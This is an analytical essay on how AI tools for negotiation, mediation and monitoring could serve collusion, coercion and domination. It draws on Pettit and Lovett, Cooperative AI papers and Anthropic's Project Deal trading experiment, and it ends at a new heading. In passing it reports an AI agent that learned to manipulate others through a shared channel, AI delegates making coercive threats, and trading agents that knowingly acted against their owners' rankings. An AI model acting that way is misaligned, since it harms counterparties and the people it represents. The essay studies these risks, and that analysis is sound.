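# How AI Tools for Coordination Can Serve Domination

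## What AI coordination tools do, and what counts as domination

AI coordination tools are AI systems that help people, firms or states find, negotiate, monitor, enforce or adjudicate agreements. Some act for one side, as a lawyer or broker does. Others mediate, proposing terms to all sides. Many agreements that would leave everyone better off never happen because talks are slow, nobody trusts the other side's figures, or checking compliance would mean revealing secrets. Capable AI could make these obstacles much easier to overcome. It would also make it easier for firms to fix prices and for a strong state to control weaker ones. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020), which laid out the field, lists collusion and coercion among its possible downsides.

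### Six tools and one fishery

Three hypothetical states, Arden, Borey and Calder, fish the same stock of cod. Arden is large and owns patrol ships and satellites, while the other two are small. All three overfish. As the stock thins, Arden earns 40 million dollars a year from it, and Borey and Calder earn 20 million each. If all three kept to a catch limit, their total would rise from 80 to 110 million. The extra 30 million is the surplus, which is what the parties together gain from a deal compared with having none.

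*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes six tools that could help groups reach agreement, roughly in order of how feasible they are now. The most feasible is facilitation, in which an AI system privately interviews between 3 and 300 people, maps where they agree, drafts a proposal and revises it as they object. In a dispute over cod quotas, for example, skippers, scientists and ministries might discover within a week that they all accept that cod are declining and disagree only about which past years should set each state's share.

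In automated negotiation, each state briefs an AI delegate that bargains on its behalf. The delegates talk through a neutral AI mediator, which hears private information from everyone and searches for terms all would accept. Calder might confide that it would settle for any quota worth more than 20 million a year, because that is what it would get by walking away (its outside option). If the mediator leaked this figure, Calder could lose its whole share of the surplus. Forethought concedes that states will sometimes gain by lying to the mediator, because theorems about bargaining rule out a scheme that always rewards honesty and still finds every good deal. It also concedes that the security needed for high-stakes talks does not exist yet.

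Arbitration settles disputes that arise after an agreement is signed. Suppose Calder lands 900 tonnes more fish than agreed and blames a faulty scale. At present, a hearing might cost more than the fish are worth. An AI adjudicator collects the logs, hears both sides, gives a reasoned ruling and releases money from escrow. Paid appeals lead to human auditors and eventually to the courts.

Matchmaking tools find potential partners who do not know they should be talking. AI helpers build a profile of what each participant wants and search for a fit. They might notice, for example, that Borey's processing plants stand idle in the months when Calder's boats land the most. Companies and states can exploit these profiles if many people can see them, but hiding them from everyone would let a cartel recruit undetected. Forethought says it does not know how best to handle this.

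The last two tools both let an AI system read confidential records, but for different audiences. Oversight of institutions serves the public. A system inside a sealed environment compares a ministry's internal records with its public claims and reports the mismatches without revealing the records. Borey's parliament could learn this way that the fisheries ministry under-reports landings. Confidential monitoring serves the parties to a deal. Two organisations hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor reads everything and reports its answers, along with how reliable it considers its access, and the data is then deleted from its servers. In the fishery, the auditor would check whether each fleet kept to its quota without revealing the vessel tracks, which show where a skipper finds fish.

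Forethought says confidential versions of these tools could aid price-setting, crime rings and coup plots, but it still favours building carefully chosen versions early.

### Cooperation and its neighbours

The three states cooperate when they adjust what they do so that each ends up better off than with no deal. Cooperation doesn't require them to split the 30 million evenly. If Arden takes 24 million and leaves the others 3 million each, the deal is lopsided but still cooperative, because Borey and Calder each end up with 23 million instead of 20 million.

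Coercion is getting something from another party by threatening to make it worse off. Suppose Arden announces that its patrol ships will close the best grounds unless Borey and Calder accept quotas worth 15 million each. Closure would leave each with 10 million. Both sign, which leaves each 5 million better off than if it had refused, but 5 million worse off than if Arden had left them alone. Everyone may prefer signing to refusing in both cooperation and coercion, so to tell them apart, one has to know what would have happened without the threat.

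Collusion is cooperation among some parties, usually hidden, at the expense of others. The same three states might secretly agree to catch far fewer fish than the stock can sustain, to raise the price importers pay. Collusion can be hard to distinguish from legitimate cooperation, since a limit meant only for conservation may also raise prices for a few years. Secrecy is one sign of collusion, but a limit that changes with the market rather than with the fish stock is probably a better one.

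Hegemony is an order in which one leading actor sets and enforces the rules for the others. For example, Arden might set the quotas, patrol the grounds and fine offenders, and the small states might well earn more than before. Domination is a standing power to interfere in another party's choices at will, without a check that party helps control. An actor can dominate without coercing anyone, roughly as someone can hold a loaded gun, unrestrained by law, without pointing it. Domination needs no rules and only two parties, so an employer can dominate a single employee. A hegemon that answers to nobody dominates its followers even if it governs well, but one that its followers can overrule does not.

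### Power that nobody uses

That last claim, the contentious one, comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett, who belong to the republican school (named after the Roman republic, not any modern party). Republicans hold that people are free when nobody is in a position to be their master.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Arden would remove an option by striking Calder's boats off the register of licensed vessels, replace one by charging a fee for the eastern grounds, and misrepresent one by circulating a doctored estimate of the stock. Domination is the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not anyone uses it. Pettit's example is an employer who could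 fire a worker for speaking out at election time but chooses not to, so the worker speaks only by the employer's permission. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, makes the same point by saying that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them.

Pettit assumes that dominating a group matters because of what it does to the individuals in it, so in the fishery, the crews and the people of the coastal towns are the ones with a complaint. One state can still dominate another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a colony that an imperial power leaves mostly alone. After independence, the colony's own government may interfere in people's lives more than the empire did, but republicans count independence as a gain in freedom.

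The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that if a mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, everyone seems to dominate everyone, since any group could gang up on any outsider. Pettit answers by distinguishing an agent that has the power to interfere from one that might someday exist. Borey and Calder could in principle build a joint navy and blockade Arden, but they have no navy and no plan, so they do not dominate it. Lovett adds a case in between, the "latent team", which is a group that has already solved the problem of acting together or is about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains it with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant. The diners have agreed on nothing, yet each can count on the rest for support in throwing him out.

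This has an awkward consequence for coordination tools, which are meant to solve the problem of acting together. A scattered group that cannot organise against an outsider today might become a latent team as soon as its members share a good facilitator and a good matchmaker. On Lovett's account, the group would then dominate the outsider before it had done anything.

Pettit and Lovett disagree about what sort of check ends domination. Lovett thinks it is enough for effective rules, known to everyone concerned, to reliably constrain the powerful. He imagines a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the group, but it now dominates the others less. By the same reasoning, his earlier work accepted that apartheid, under strict adherence to explicit rules, might cease to be domination while remaining oppressive. Pettit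 requires that the people subject to a power share in controlling it. In one of his examples, retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and orders him to return it only on a day's notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return it sooner, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

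If Arden alone wrote a quota formula, published it in full and left it to an independent court, the formula would mostly satisfy Lovett but hardly satisfy Pettit. An automatic fine that all three states drafted and can jointly repeal would satisfy both, even when it hurts the state being fined. Pettit's demand seems the right one for AI tools, because software can apply a rule with perfect consistency and in full public view even if a single party wrote that rule for its own benefit.

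### A kindly master, a hard bargainer, an honest mediator

The oldest test of the theory is the case of the kindly master. A slave whose master never hits him suffers little interference, and one who learns to read the master's moods suffers even less. Republicans deny that either slave is freer as a result, because only a change in the laws or customs that give the master his power would make them freer. Likewise, Arden would dominate its neighbours even if it ran the vessel register for decades and never struck off a boat.

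If Arden instead holds out for 24 of the 30 million without lies or threats, Borey and Calder can turn the offer down and be left where they were. Pettit holds that a rejectable offer adds an option and takes none away, whereas an offer nobody can reject reduces freedom just as a penalty does, however welcome it is. In earlier work, Lovett reached a similar conclusion by looking at exit costs, arguing that the harder a relationship is to leave, the more dependent on it one is. Suppose Calder had closed its own harbours and sent all its fish through Arden's ports, so that no deal meant ruin. Calder would then have no real way to refuse the same demand from Arden, or even a much milder one. Pettit counts bargaining advantages of this kind, such as those of employers over workers or lenders over debtors, among the arrangements that expose people to domination. How harsh or generous the terms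 are is therefore only weak evidence of whether one party dominates another.

The case closest to actual AI coordination tools is the honest mediator. This would be an AI that has run the quota talks for ten years without leaking a number or slanting a summary, but under a treaty that gives no state the right to replace it, inspect it, or make a proposal except through it. Pettit treats agenda-setting as one way of removing options and manipulation as one way of misrepresenting them. On his account, whoever can do both at will dominates the parties, even with a clean record. Lovett would first ask whether public rules bind the mediator. If they reliably did, much of the complaint would no longer apply.

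Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents dominate, using institutions and systems as their means. If a company or one of Arden's ministries can retrain the mediator whenever it likes, that company or ministry is the dominator. If nobody can, it is less clear who dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions warehouse workers whose hours and jobs depend on an algorithm they have no way to contest, and some theorists would say that a system itself can dominate. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably brings about a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. An AI mediator might pass that test, although he applies it to town councils and teams of life-savers. Whoever or whatever dominates, the remedy is to give the three states the power to dismiss the mediator.

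### Counting only what happens

Many philosophers think this goes too far. Marilyn Friedman argues that domination requires actual or attempted interference, because otherwise gentle giants would dominate everyone smaller than they are and gifted talkers would dominate the gullible. Eva Kittay holds that a carer's unequal power over a dependent becomes domination only when the carer abuses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a historical example: if Columbus had sailed around the margins of the Americas without landing, it would be odd to call the result European domination. Other critics, including Robert Goodin and Ian Carter, suspect that non-domination is just a more obscure name for security against interference.

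On a strict reading of Friedman's view, the kindly master and the honest mediator do not dominate anyone until they interfere arbitrarily or try to. Those who think in terms of security judge both cases by how likely such interference is, and they treat ten years without it as decent evidence that it is unlikely. Everyone agrees that a hard bargainer does not dominate people who can refuse the offer. If refusing would ruin them, Pettit already counts the case as domination, while Friedman does so only once the bargainer interferes arbitrarily or tries to.

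The narrower view misses how people with reason to be afraid adjust their behavior in advance. Victoria Costa points out that, on this view, a man would not dominate his wife even if she escaped interference only by ingratiating herself or keeping out of his way. States adjust in this way too. Calder, nervous about its place on the register, might start voting with Arden in trade talks unrelated to fish. Arden would not have interfered or even asked for anything, yet Calder would have made a concession. An account that leaves out such concessions is a poor guide to tools whose owners will rarely need to threaten anyone.

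Republicans can answer the gentle giants objection fairly well. A giant who would go to prison for assault cannot hit people at will in the sense that matters. Pettit also limits the serious complaint to choices that are important for flourishing in a given society. Access to the fishing grounds that feed a coastal town surely qualifies. He sets the level of protection by an "eyeball test", under which people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He also grants that we should worry more when interference is more likely, so the critics' odds can still help us decide which unchecked power to deal with first.

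### One monitor under two kinds of control

Suppose the three states adopt the confidential monitor. An AI auditor uses data from satellites and harbour scales to report each month only whether each fleet stayed within its quota. The states appoint the operator together. All three must consent to any change in the code, and any one of them can call in an outside panel with the power to dismiss the operator. All three receive each report at the same time, and Arden is as exposed to a bad finding as Calder. The raw vessel tracks stay sealed until the operator deletes them.

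Joint control helps prevent domination here in a way that equal power would not. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt describes two evenly matched gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other at will, and argues that they dominate each other. Lovett now agrees. Three states would be in a similar position if each could blind the monitor on its own.

If Arden hosted the same model, with the same sensors and accuracy, its officials could open the raw tracks and learn where Calder's skippers find their fish. They could also withhold a report about Arden's own fleet, add a question to the monthly list, or cut Borey off. If they did none of this for ten years, the catches, the cod stock and incomes would be the same as under joint control, and someone who counts only interference or loss would have to call the two arrangements equal. For Pettit, the arrangements differ from the first day, and the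 clauses on who may open the tracks, change the code and dismiss the operator show the difference.

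## The argument that more cooperative skill is good for everyone

If the same monitor can serve three states equally or put one of them in charge of the others, it is reasonable to ask whether anyone should build it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives a cautious yes for cooperative skill in general, meaning the ability to understand other agents, communicate with them, make commitments that others believe, and build institutions. Most of the paper urges AI researchers to work on these abilities. Near the end, it lists the ways this could do harm, then offers a hypothesis about why the good should usually outweigh the harm.

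### How cooperative skill does harm

Cooperation helps the people who cooperate, more or less by definition, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone else. Dafoe and colleagues mention criminals who use reputation systems and cryptocurrencies to do business with each other on the dark web, and bidders who rig an auction by agreeing on prices. They add that a country whose people work together better may become more dangerous to its rivals. Societies forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as sharing answers in an exam, for similar reasons.

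Coercive skill also comes as a by-product of cooperative skill. An AI delegate that works out what Calder most needs from a fishing agreement has also worked out what to threaten. If it can make an honest promise believable, it can probably do the same for a lie. Even the ability to make promises people can rely on, which looks entirely cooperative, can help with extortion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ransomware, which works better when the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

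Developers can't easily leave the coercive part out, because a lot of cooperation depends on punishment. A contract is useful because each side accepts a penalty for breaking it, and the fishing treaty would probably not last long without fines. Training raises a similar problem. Dafoe and colleagues think that competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill, so it may be a good way to teach AI systems too. But systems that learn in rival teams may also learn to fight. Hammond and colleagues also worry that if developers select agents for beating others, rather than for doing well, the agents may become aggressive or spiteful.

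### Why the benefits might still win

The hypothesis is that large, broadly distributed increases in cooperative skill tend to make people better off on balance. Dafoe and colleagues support it with two theoretical arguments and one historical argument.

The argument starts from the fact that cooperators gain directly, whereas harm to outsiders is a side effect. If many people become better at cooperating, the total direct gains should often exceed the harm. The obvious objection is that a side effect can be bigger than the main effect. If six of ten actors cooperate and gain 5 each, and the other four lose 10 each as a result, the six gain 30 and the four lose 40, so the total falls by 10. If nine cooperate instead, they gain 45 and the one outsider loses 10, so the total rises by 35.

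If *k* of the ten are insiders, the net gain is 5*k* − 10(10 − *k*), or 15*k* − 100, which turns positive at seven. If each insider gains *g* and each outsider loses *l*, the total rises only if the group includes more than *l*/(*g* + *l*) of everyone, which is two thirds here. The idea of cooperation doesn't determine that ratio. When insiders only divide up what they take from outsiders, the total cannot rise, however many insiders there are. The example also makes large groups look better by holding each outsider's loss at 10. If a group of nine took as much from its one outsider as the group of six took from four, that outsider would lose 40 and the total would rise by only 5.

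Dafoe and colleagues more or less accept this. They say the strength of the argument depends on the social context and the kind of skill, and they call the matter an open question.

They next argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They compare coercion to chess. If two equally rated players both improve by 200 rating points, each still expects to score half. If only one improves, that player expects about three points from every four games. Cooperation is different because people benefit from helping others get better at it.

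The argument is weak where the chess comparison is, because the comparison works only if both players train. How much the outcome changes when one side is more skilled is an empirical question, and there is now some evidence from AI negotiators. But even if everyone gains skill equally, everyone can end up worse off. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three competing AI reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people are unable to dine. Nobody makes a threat, but the situation has the structure of an arms race, in which the two sides' efforts cancel out and resources are wasted.

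Dafoe and colleagues have a partial reply. They say the argument fits best when coercion only moves wealth around, and that destructive abilities often cancel out too, through deterrence. As evidence, they cite how nuclear-armed leaders have greatly moderated their aggression towards each other. This has held so far, but it is weak evidence of what will happen when many more actors can easily make credible threats. Hammond and colleagues describe the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated. It made the deterrent more credible by leaving little chance to stop a mistake. Republican theorists would add that two evenly matched gunslingers still dominate each other, even when their threats cancel out.

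The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have generally done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave way to multicellular organisms and then to colonies, and tribes gave way to cities, states and globalisation. Better cooperative skill should therefore favour larger and more inclusive groups.

This is the weakest of the three arguments, because a group can win without benefiting its members or neighbors. *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises* (2025) describes Choi and Bowles's hypothesis about "parochial altruism", in which people make sacrifices for their own group and are often hostile to others. If human cooperation evolved this way, kindness within the group and aggression toward outsiders evolved together. *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011) adds that groups can hold together because powerful members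 stop weaker ones from competing. In its most extreme example, one species in effect enslaves another and gains by keeping its captives from wasting energy on rivalry, which shows that a large, orderly and productive group can include slaves.

Dafoe and colleagues hedge the historical claim but do not answer this objection. They even strengthen the objection by saying that competition between groups plausibly drove all the major transitions. The account of cooperation's success leaves out the tribes that lost those competitions.

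### What "broadly distributed" has to do

All three arguments depend on the skill being widespread. If only a few actors gain it, the direct benefits go to those few, the coercive gains do not cancel out, and the historical trend towards inclusive groups is not relevant. The hypothesis therefore gives no reassurance about a world where one company or state has much better AI delegates and monitors than anyone else, and Dafoe and colleagues do not claim that it does. Whether the tools will spread widely is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on who gets them first.

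Forethought sets a similar condition for "charter tech", tools that would help people foresee how voting rules, company charters or treaty clauses will play out. The same analysis that lets a parliament repair a loophole also lets someone else use the loophole to seize control. Forethought thinks such tools could still be very beneficial, provided they are transparent and many people have them.

The argument has a gap even if everyone has the skill, because the arithmetic above depends on who is in the group. If all ten actors had equally good matchmakers and negotiators, six of them could still use theirs to form a majority and vote themselves what belongs to the other four. The four could resist better than they could without tools, for instance by offering two of the six a better deal. Spreading the skill therefore probably helps, but it does not ensure that everyone is included in the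 group.

Total welfare is much higher with nine insiders. The nine could pay the outsider 10 to make up its loss and still be 35 ahead. If the payments are voluntary, the outsider loses nothing while they last, but it depends on the goodwill of nine organised actors who could stop paying or shut it out of their markets whenever they chose. On Pettit's account, they dominate it. The outsider may even be in a weaker position than when six faced four, because it then had three possible allies and now has none. Making the group broader can therefore raise total welfare while leaving whoever remains outside more exposed. The hypothesis is about welfare, so someone could accept it in full and still worry about domination.

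### Skills that might favour cooperation

Spreading cooperative skill is not enough, so it would help to know which skills are much more useful for cooperation than for coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest several candidates, mostly as questions for research.

A multilateral commitment takes effect only when several parties consent to it, while a unilateral commitment needs no one else's consent. Arden could act alone to program its patrol ships to close the best fishing grounds unless its neighbours accept a bad quota. A treaty that fines any state that overfishes needs all three signatures, so Borey and Calder can refuse one that harms them.

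This seems to be the best of the proposals, but it protects only those whose consent is required. Arden and Borey could sign a multilateral contract to keep Calder out. Calder's signature would also mean little if Arden had threatened Calder beforehand. The line between unilateral and multilateral commitments is also blurry. In the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state commits its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a set of unilateral promises like these can amount to a multilateral one. A ban on unilateral commitments would therefore prevent some useful cooperation.

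Hammond and colleagues propose limits on commitment. They want humans to stay involved where the stakes are high and research on AI systems that can renegotiate a commitment fairly when circumstances change. They also recognize that actors will resist these limits, because a threat may be credible only to the extent that no human can call it off, which gives whoever makes it a reason to remove the human.

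Dafoe and colleagues also suggest messages that the listener can ignore. Game theorists call this "cheap talk" because the messages are free to send and bind nobody. If listening tends to leave Calder worse off, it can stop, so on balance the channel should not hurt it. But Calder has to notice the harm first, and Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Blumenkamp and Prorok in which an AI agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. Ignoring a message also doesn't protect Calder when a real commitment backs it. If Arden's ships will close the grounds anyway, Calder gains nothing by not reading the warning.

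The remaining candidates, which make honesty easier, include trusted mediators, hardware that can verify observations, norms against lying, and reputation systems. For reputation systems, Hammond and colleagues propose giving AI agents unique identifiers, so that an agent cannot escape its record by changing its name. They concede that an agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but think this will often be less viable because the agent has to absorb the losses from each threat it carries out and then escape punishment. Small extortionists may struggle to do both, but a dominant state or company is the actor most able to, so the safeguard is weakest where domination is the main concern.

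Some of these mechanisms now have experimental support. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes *CoopEval* (2026), in which six language models played games where each player does better by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. On a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (full cooperation), the models averaged 0.072 without help. They averaged 0.801 when they could agree on contracts that moved payoffs between them depending on what each did, and 0.695 when they could hand their decisions to a mediator whose choice depended on which other players had also done so. They averaged 0.587 when they played the same partner repeatedly, and 0.321 when they were shown a partner's recent record. Adding the records of that partner's former partners lowered the score to 0.227, perhaps because the models could not make good use of so much history.

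Contracts and mediators, two of the devices that Dafoe and colleagues favoured, therefore worked best, at least in these versions. But the scores measure only how well the players did. Tewolde also reports a theorem that any of these mechanisms can in principle sustain an outcome that is better for every player than a stable outcome of the original game. This condition does not consider anyone outside the game, so firms fixing a price would meet it regardless of the effect on their customers. Tewolde recognises the problem and is studying whether the mechanisms can support useful cooperation without harming third parties or exposing weaker agents to exploitation.

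The search for cooperative skills that are safe to promote has become a funding policy. At the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation, which supports research in the field, should favour skills that reliably raise welfare over those that are dangerously dual-use. Doing so requires a way to measure the difference, and the foundation has since funded Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to develop measures of coercive capability in AI systems.

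The difference between cooperation and collusion may not lie in the skills involved. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course for newcomers, treats essentially every ability to influence others as dual-use and finds no clear technical line between the two. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) calls this difficulty the "boundary problem" and lists it as an open challenge. One would expect this difficulty if a contract between two firms can be harmless or ruinous depending on who is left out.

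Trivedi and colleagues go further, arguing that cooperation is a process rather than a capability that developers can scale up. In this process, many actors adapt to one another and settle into one of several possible stable arrangements. Some of these arrangements are much better than others, and they can differ in who benefits. A more capable system may even upset a good arrangement by exploiting its weak points faster than people and institutions can respond. If they are right, testing one model's cooperative skill in isolation will not show how that model affects a society. They propose testing AI systems against counterparts that adapt to them, and designing the surrounding institutions as part of the system.

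## Bargaining and coercion when one side has the better AI

Parties bargain over how to divide a surplus. An AI delegate could win its owner a larger share by finding a better alternative to the deal, learning how little the other side would accept, or making a threat. Only the threat is coercion, but all three can lead to similar terms, so an observer cannot tell from the terms alone which one the delegate used.

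### Dividing 100 million

Suppose Arden and Calder could build a shared cannery that earns 100 million dollars a year. Without it, each would earn 20 million from its own small cannery, so the surplus is 60 million. The Nash bargaining solution is the standard prediction of how two equally skilled parties would divide the money. It picks the split that maximizes the product of the two gains, where a party's gain is its share minus its outside option. With 50 million each, both gain 30, and 30 × 30 is 900. A 60–40 split gives gains of 40 and 20, whose product is 800.

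Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other deal could make one party better off without making the other worse off, parties in identical positions get identical shares, the outcome doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, and removing options that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the outcome. When the parties are dividing money, the rule gives each its outside option plus half the surplus. If *a* and *c* are what Arden and Calder would earn without a deal, Arden gets 50 + (*a* − *c*)/2.

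If Arden now gets better AI, its matchmaking tool might find a foreign company willing to pay 50 million a year for Arden's fish. Joining the shared cannery would mean giving up that deal, so the surplus would shrink to 30 million, and Arden would get 65 million to Calder's 35 million.

Arden's delegate might instead work out which shipments Calder's own cannery cannot run without, and threaten to have patrol ships stop them. If the threat is credible, Calder's outside option falls to zero, the surplus becomes 80 million, and the split becomes 60–40.

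Arden's delegate might instead infer from Calder's messages that Calder would settle for 20 million, and commit to a single final offer slightly above that amount. Arden would keep about 80 million. The Nash solution does not cover this tactic because it does not let either side commit first.

| What Arden's AI does | Arden without a deal | Calder without a deal | Arden's share | Calder's share |
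|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Finds another buyer | 50 | 20 | 65 | 35 |
| Makes a credible threat | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Learns Calder's limit and makes a final offer | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The final offer works this well only because Arden knows Calder's reservation price. If Arden knew only that the price was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 million, its best final offer would be 40 million, which Calder is sure to accept. Offering 30 million would leave Arden with 70 million if Calder accepted, but Calder would refuse a quarter of the time, so Arden's average payoff would drop from 60 million to 57.5 million. Calder therefore gains 20 million by keeping its reservation price secret.

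Under the formula, a threat can work as well as a better alternative. The split is 60–40 whether Arden raises its own outside option by 20 million or cuts Calder's by 20 million. But a threat improves Arden's share only if it costs Arden less than it costs Calder. If stopping the shipments also cost Arden 20 million a year, both outside options would fall to zero and the split would return to 50–50. The same happens if Calder answers with an equally damaging threat, which is the sense in which coercive skill cancels out. In both cases, though, the two states are left with nothing if the talks fail, instead of 40 million between them.

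### Which deals are coercive

The final offer gives Calder the worst terms in the table, but it is not coercion, because Calder can refuse and still earn the 20 million it earned before. The threat leaves Calder with twice as much, but it is coercion, because refusing would now cost Calder its existing income. The foreign buyer leaves Calder 15 million worse off than an even split would. This is not coercion either, because Calder can still earn as much without a deal as before, and it had no claim on Arden's fish. A hard bargain may still be unfair. Arden may also have learned Calder's limit by reading its mail, which would be wrong for a reason other than coercion.

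All this takes Calder's 20 million as the baseline for judging whether refusing leaves it worse off. In real disputes, the baseline is harder to agree on. Suppose Arden has let Calder's fish through its harbour free of charge for ten years, and now says it will stop unless Calder accepts the smaller share. This is a threat if the baseline is the last ten years, but if the baseline is what Arden owes Calder, which may be nothing, Arden is asking for something in return for a favour. Or suppose Arden's boats have cut Calder's nets for years, and Arden offers to stop for a fee. The offer improves on the past, but most people would call it extortion, because Arden had no right to cut the nets.

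Arden can also change the baseline against which its offers are judged. It could close the harbour in January without asking for anything, then offer in March to reopen it in return for a larger share. The offer looks generous compared with keeping the harbour closed.

The most useful question is probably what would have happened to Calder if Arden had wanted nothing from it. This question deals with the January closure, but the case of the nets also depends on what Arden was entitled to do. Arden will say that it would have closed the harbour anyway, perhaps for repairs, and outsiders often cannot tell whether that is true. If an AI delegate planned the closure, its records might help. Arden would struggle to present the closure as maintenance if the planning log ranked possible closures by how much each would hurt Calder.

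### Pressure towards a deal that helps both sides

In *Coercive Cooperation*, the engineer Eric Drexler defends a kind of pressure that falls close to this line. The title refers to pressure that moves an adversary towards an arrangement good for both sides, when ignorance, institutional habit or distrust would otherwise keep it away. His example is two great powers in an AI arms race, where each can either build defences that the other can verify or seek the power to defeat the other. In his illustrative payoffs, each gets 95 if both choose defence. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both do, each may gain 100 or lose 100. On these numbers, a state should prefer the race to mutual defence only if it is more than 97.5% sure of winning.

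The two states might still race under these payoffs, because a state that seeks domination while its rival sticks to defence gets 100 instead of 95, and its rival loses 100. Drexler proposes verification, along with steps that build confidence gradually. He thinks states mostly overlook the safe option because they assume it is technically impossible.

Much of the pressure Drexler describes consists of warnings rather than coercion. He borrows the distinction between threats and warnings from the strategist Thomas Schelling. To threaten is to commit to punishing the other side, possibly harming oneself as well, while to warn is to tell the other side what will follow from the situation in any case. Telling a rival that an arms race could destroy both countries describes what the rival faces without a deal, but doesn't make it worse. Drexler also expects states to use threats, however. And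 he says that if a rival understands the defensive option and still rejects it, a military build-up would be a natural response rather than a punishment. But the state that builds up its forces controls the build-up, and the rival has only that state's word that it would have done so anyway.

A threat that pushes a rival into a deal is still coercion, even if the deal benefits both sides. Under Arden's threat, Calder ends up with 40 million, twice what it earned before the talks. The benefit might justify the coercion, but then it matters who judges the benefit. Drexler's case depends on one side understanding the other's interests better than the other side does. He suggests persuading the other side with openly published AI analysis of superhuman depth. A rival with much weaker AI would have trouble checking that analysis, even with full access to it.

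The equal payoffs of 95 also obscure who gets what. Between Arden and Calder, every split from 80–20 to 20–80 leaves both at least as well off as no deal. An actor strong enough to press for a cooperative outcome can usually press for the one it likes best. Drexler says the rival should be welcome to press back, which helps only if it is able to. His proposal would be safer if the pressure stopped once the rival agreed to negotiate, and a mediator or rule that both had accepted beforehand decided the split.

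### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a better model gets its owner better terms. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a market for 69 employees at its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting their owners.

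Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the versions differed, or which one's deals would be carried out, until they had completed a survey. The version chosen was an all-Opus market, in which the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

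Using all 782 deals from the four markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These amounts are not trivial, since the median price was $12 and the mean $20.05. An item would sell for about $5 more, a quarter of the mean, with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than with a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

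The people with weaker agents do not seem to have noticed their disadvantage. Participants scored the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning balanced. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

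This is the most troubling finding in the experiment, because people do not contest a disadvantage they cannot see. But the evidence for it is weaker than for the price effects. A 17–11 split among 28 people is compatible with either no preference or a fairly strong one for Opus. The two ends of the fairness scale represent unfairness to different parties, so opposite complaints could cancel out in the average.

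The stronger models did not win every time, contrary to the full headline of TechWyse's *Anthropic’s Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers*. The price effects are averages, and 11 of those 28 people preferred what Haiku got them. Items that Opus offered were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic also points out that the agents chose whom to deal with, so part of Opus's apparent bargaining advantage may come from finding better opportunities. The results also come from volunteers trading small things with colleagues, through models from a single developer.

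In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions. Instructions may still have mattered a little, since agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times*. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. That is good for the market as a whole, but not what every owner would want from a delegate. The report adds that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers reconcile loyalty to a client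 with a fair outcome.

### When the stronger or better-informed agent does worse

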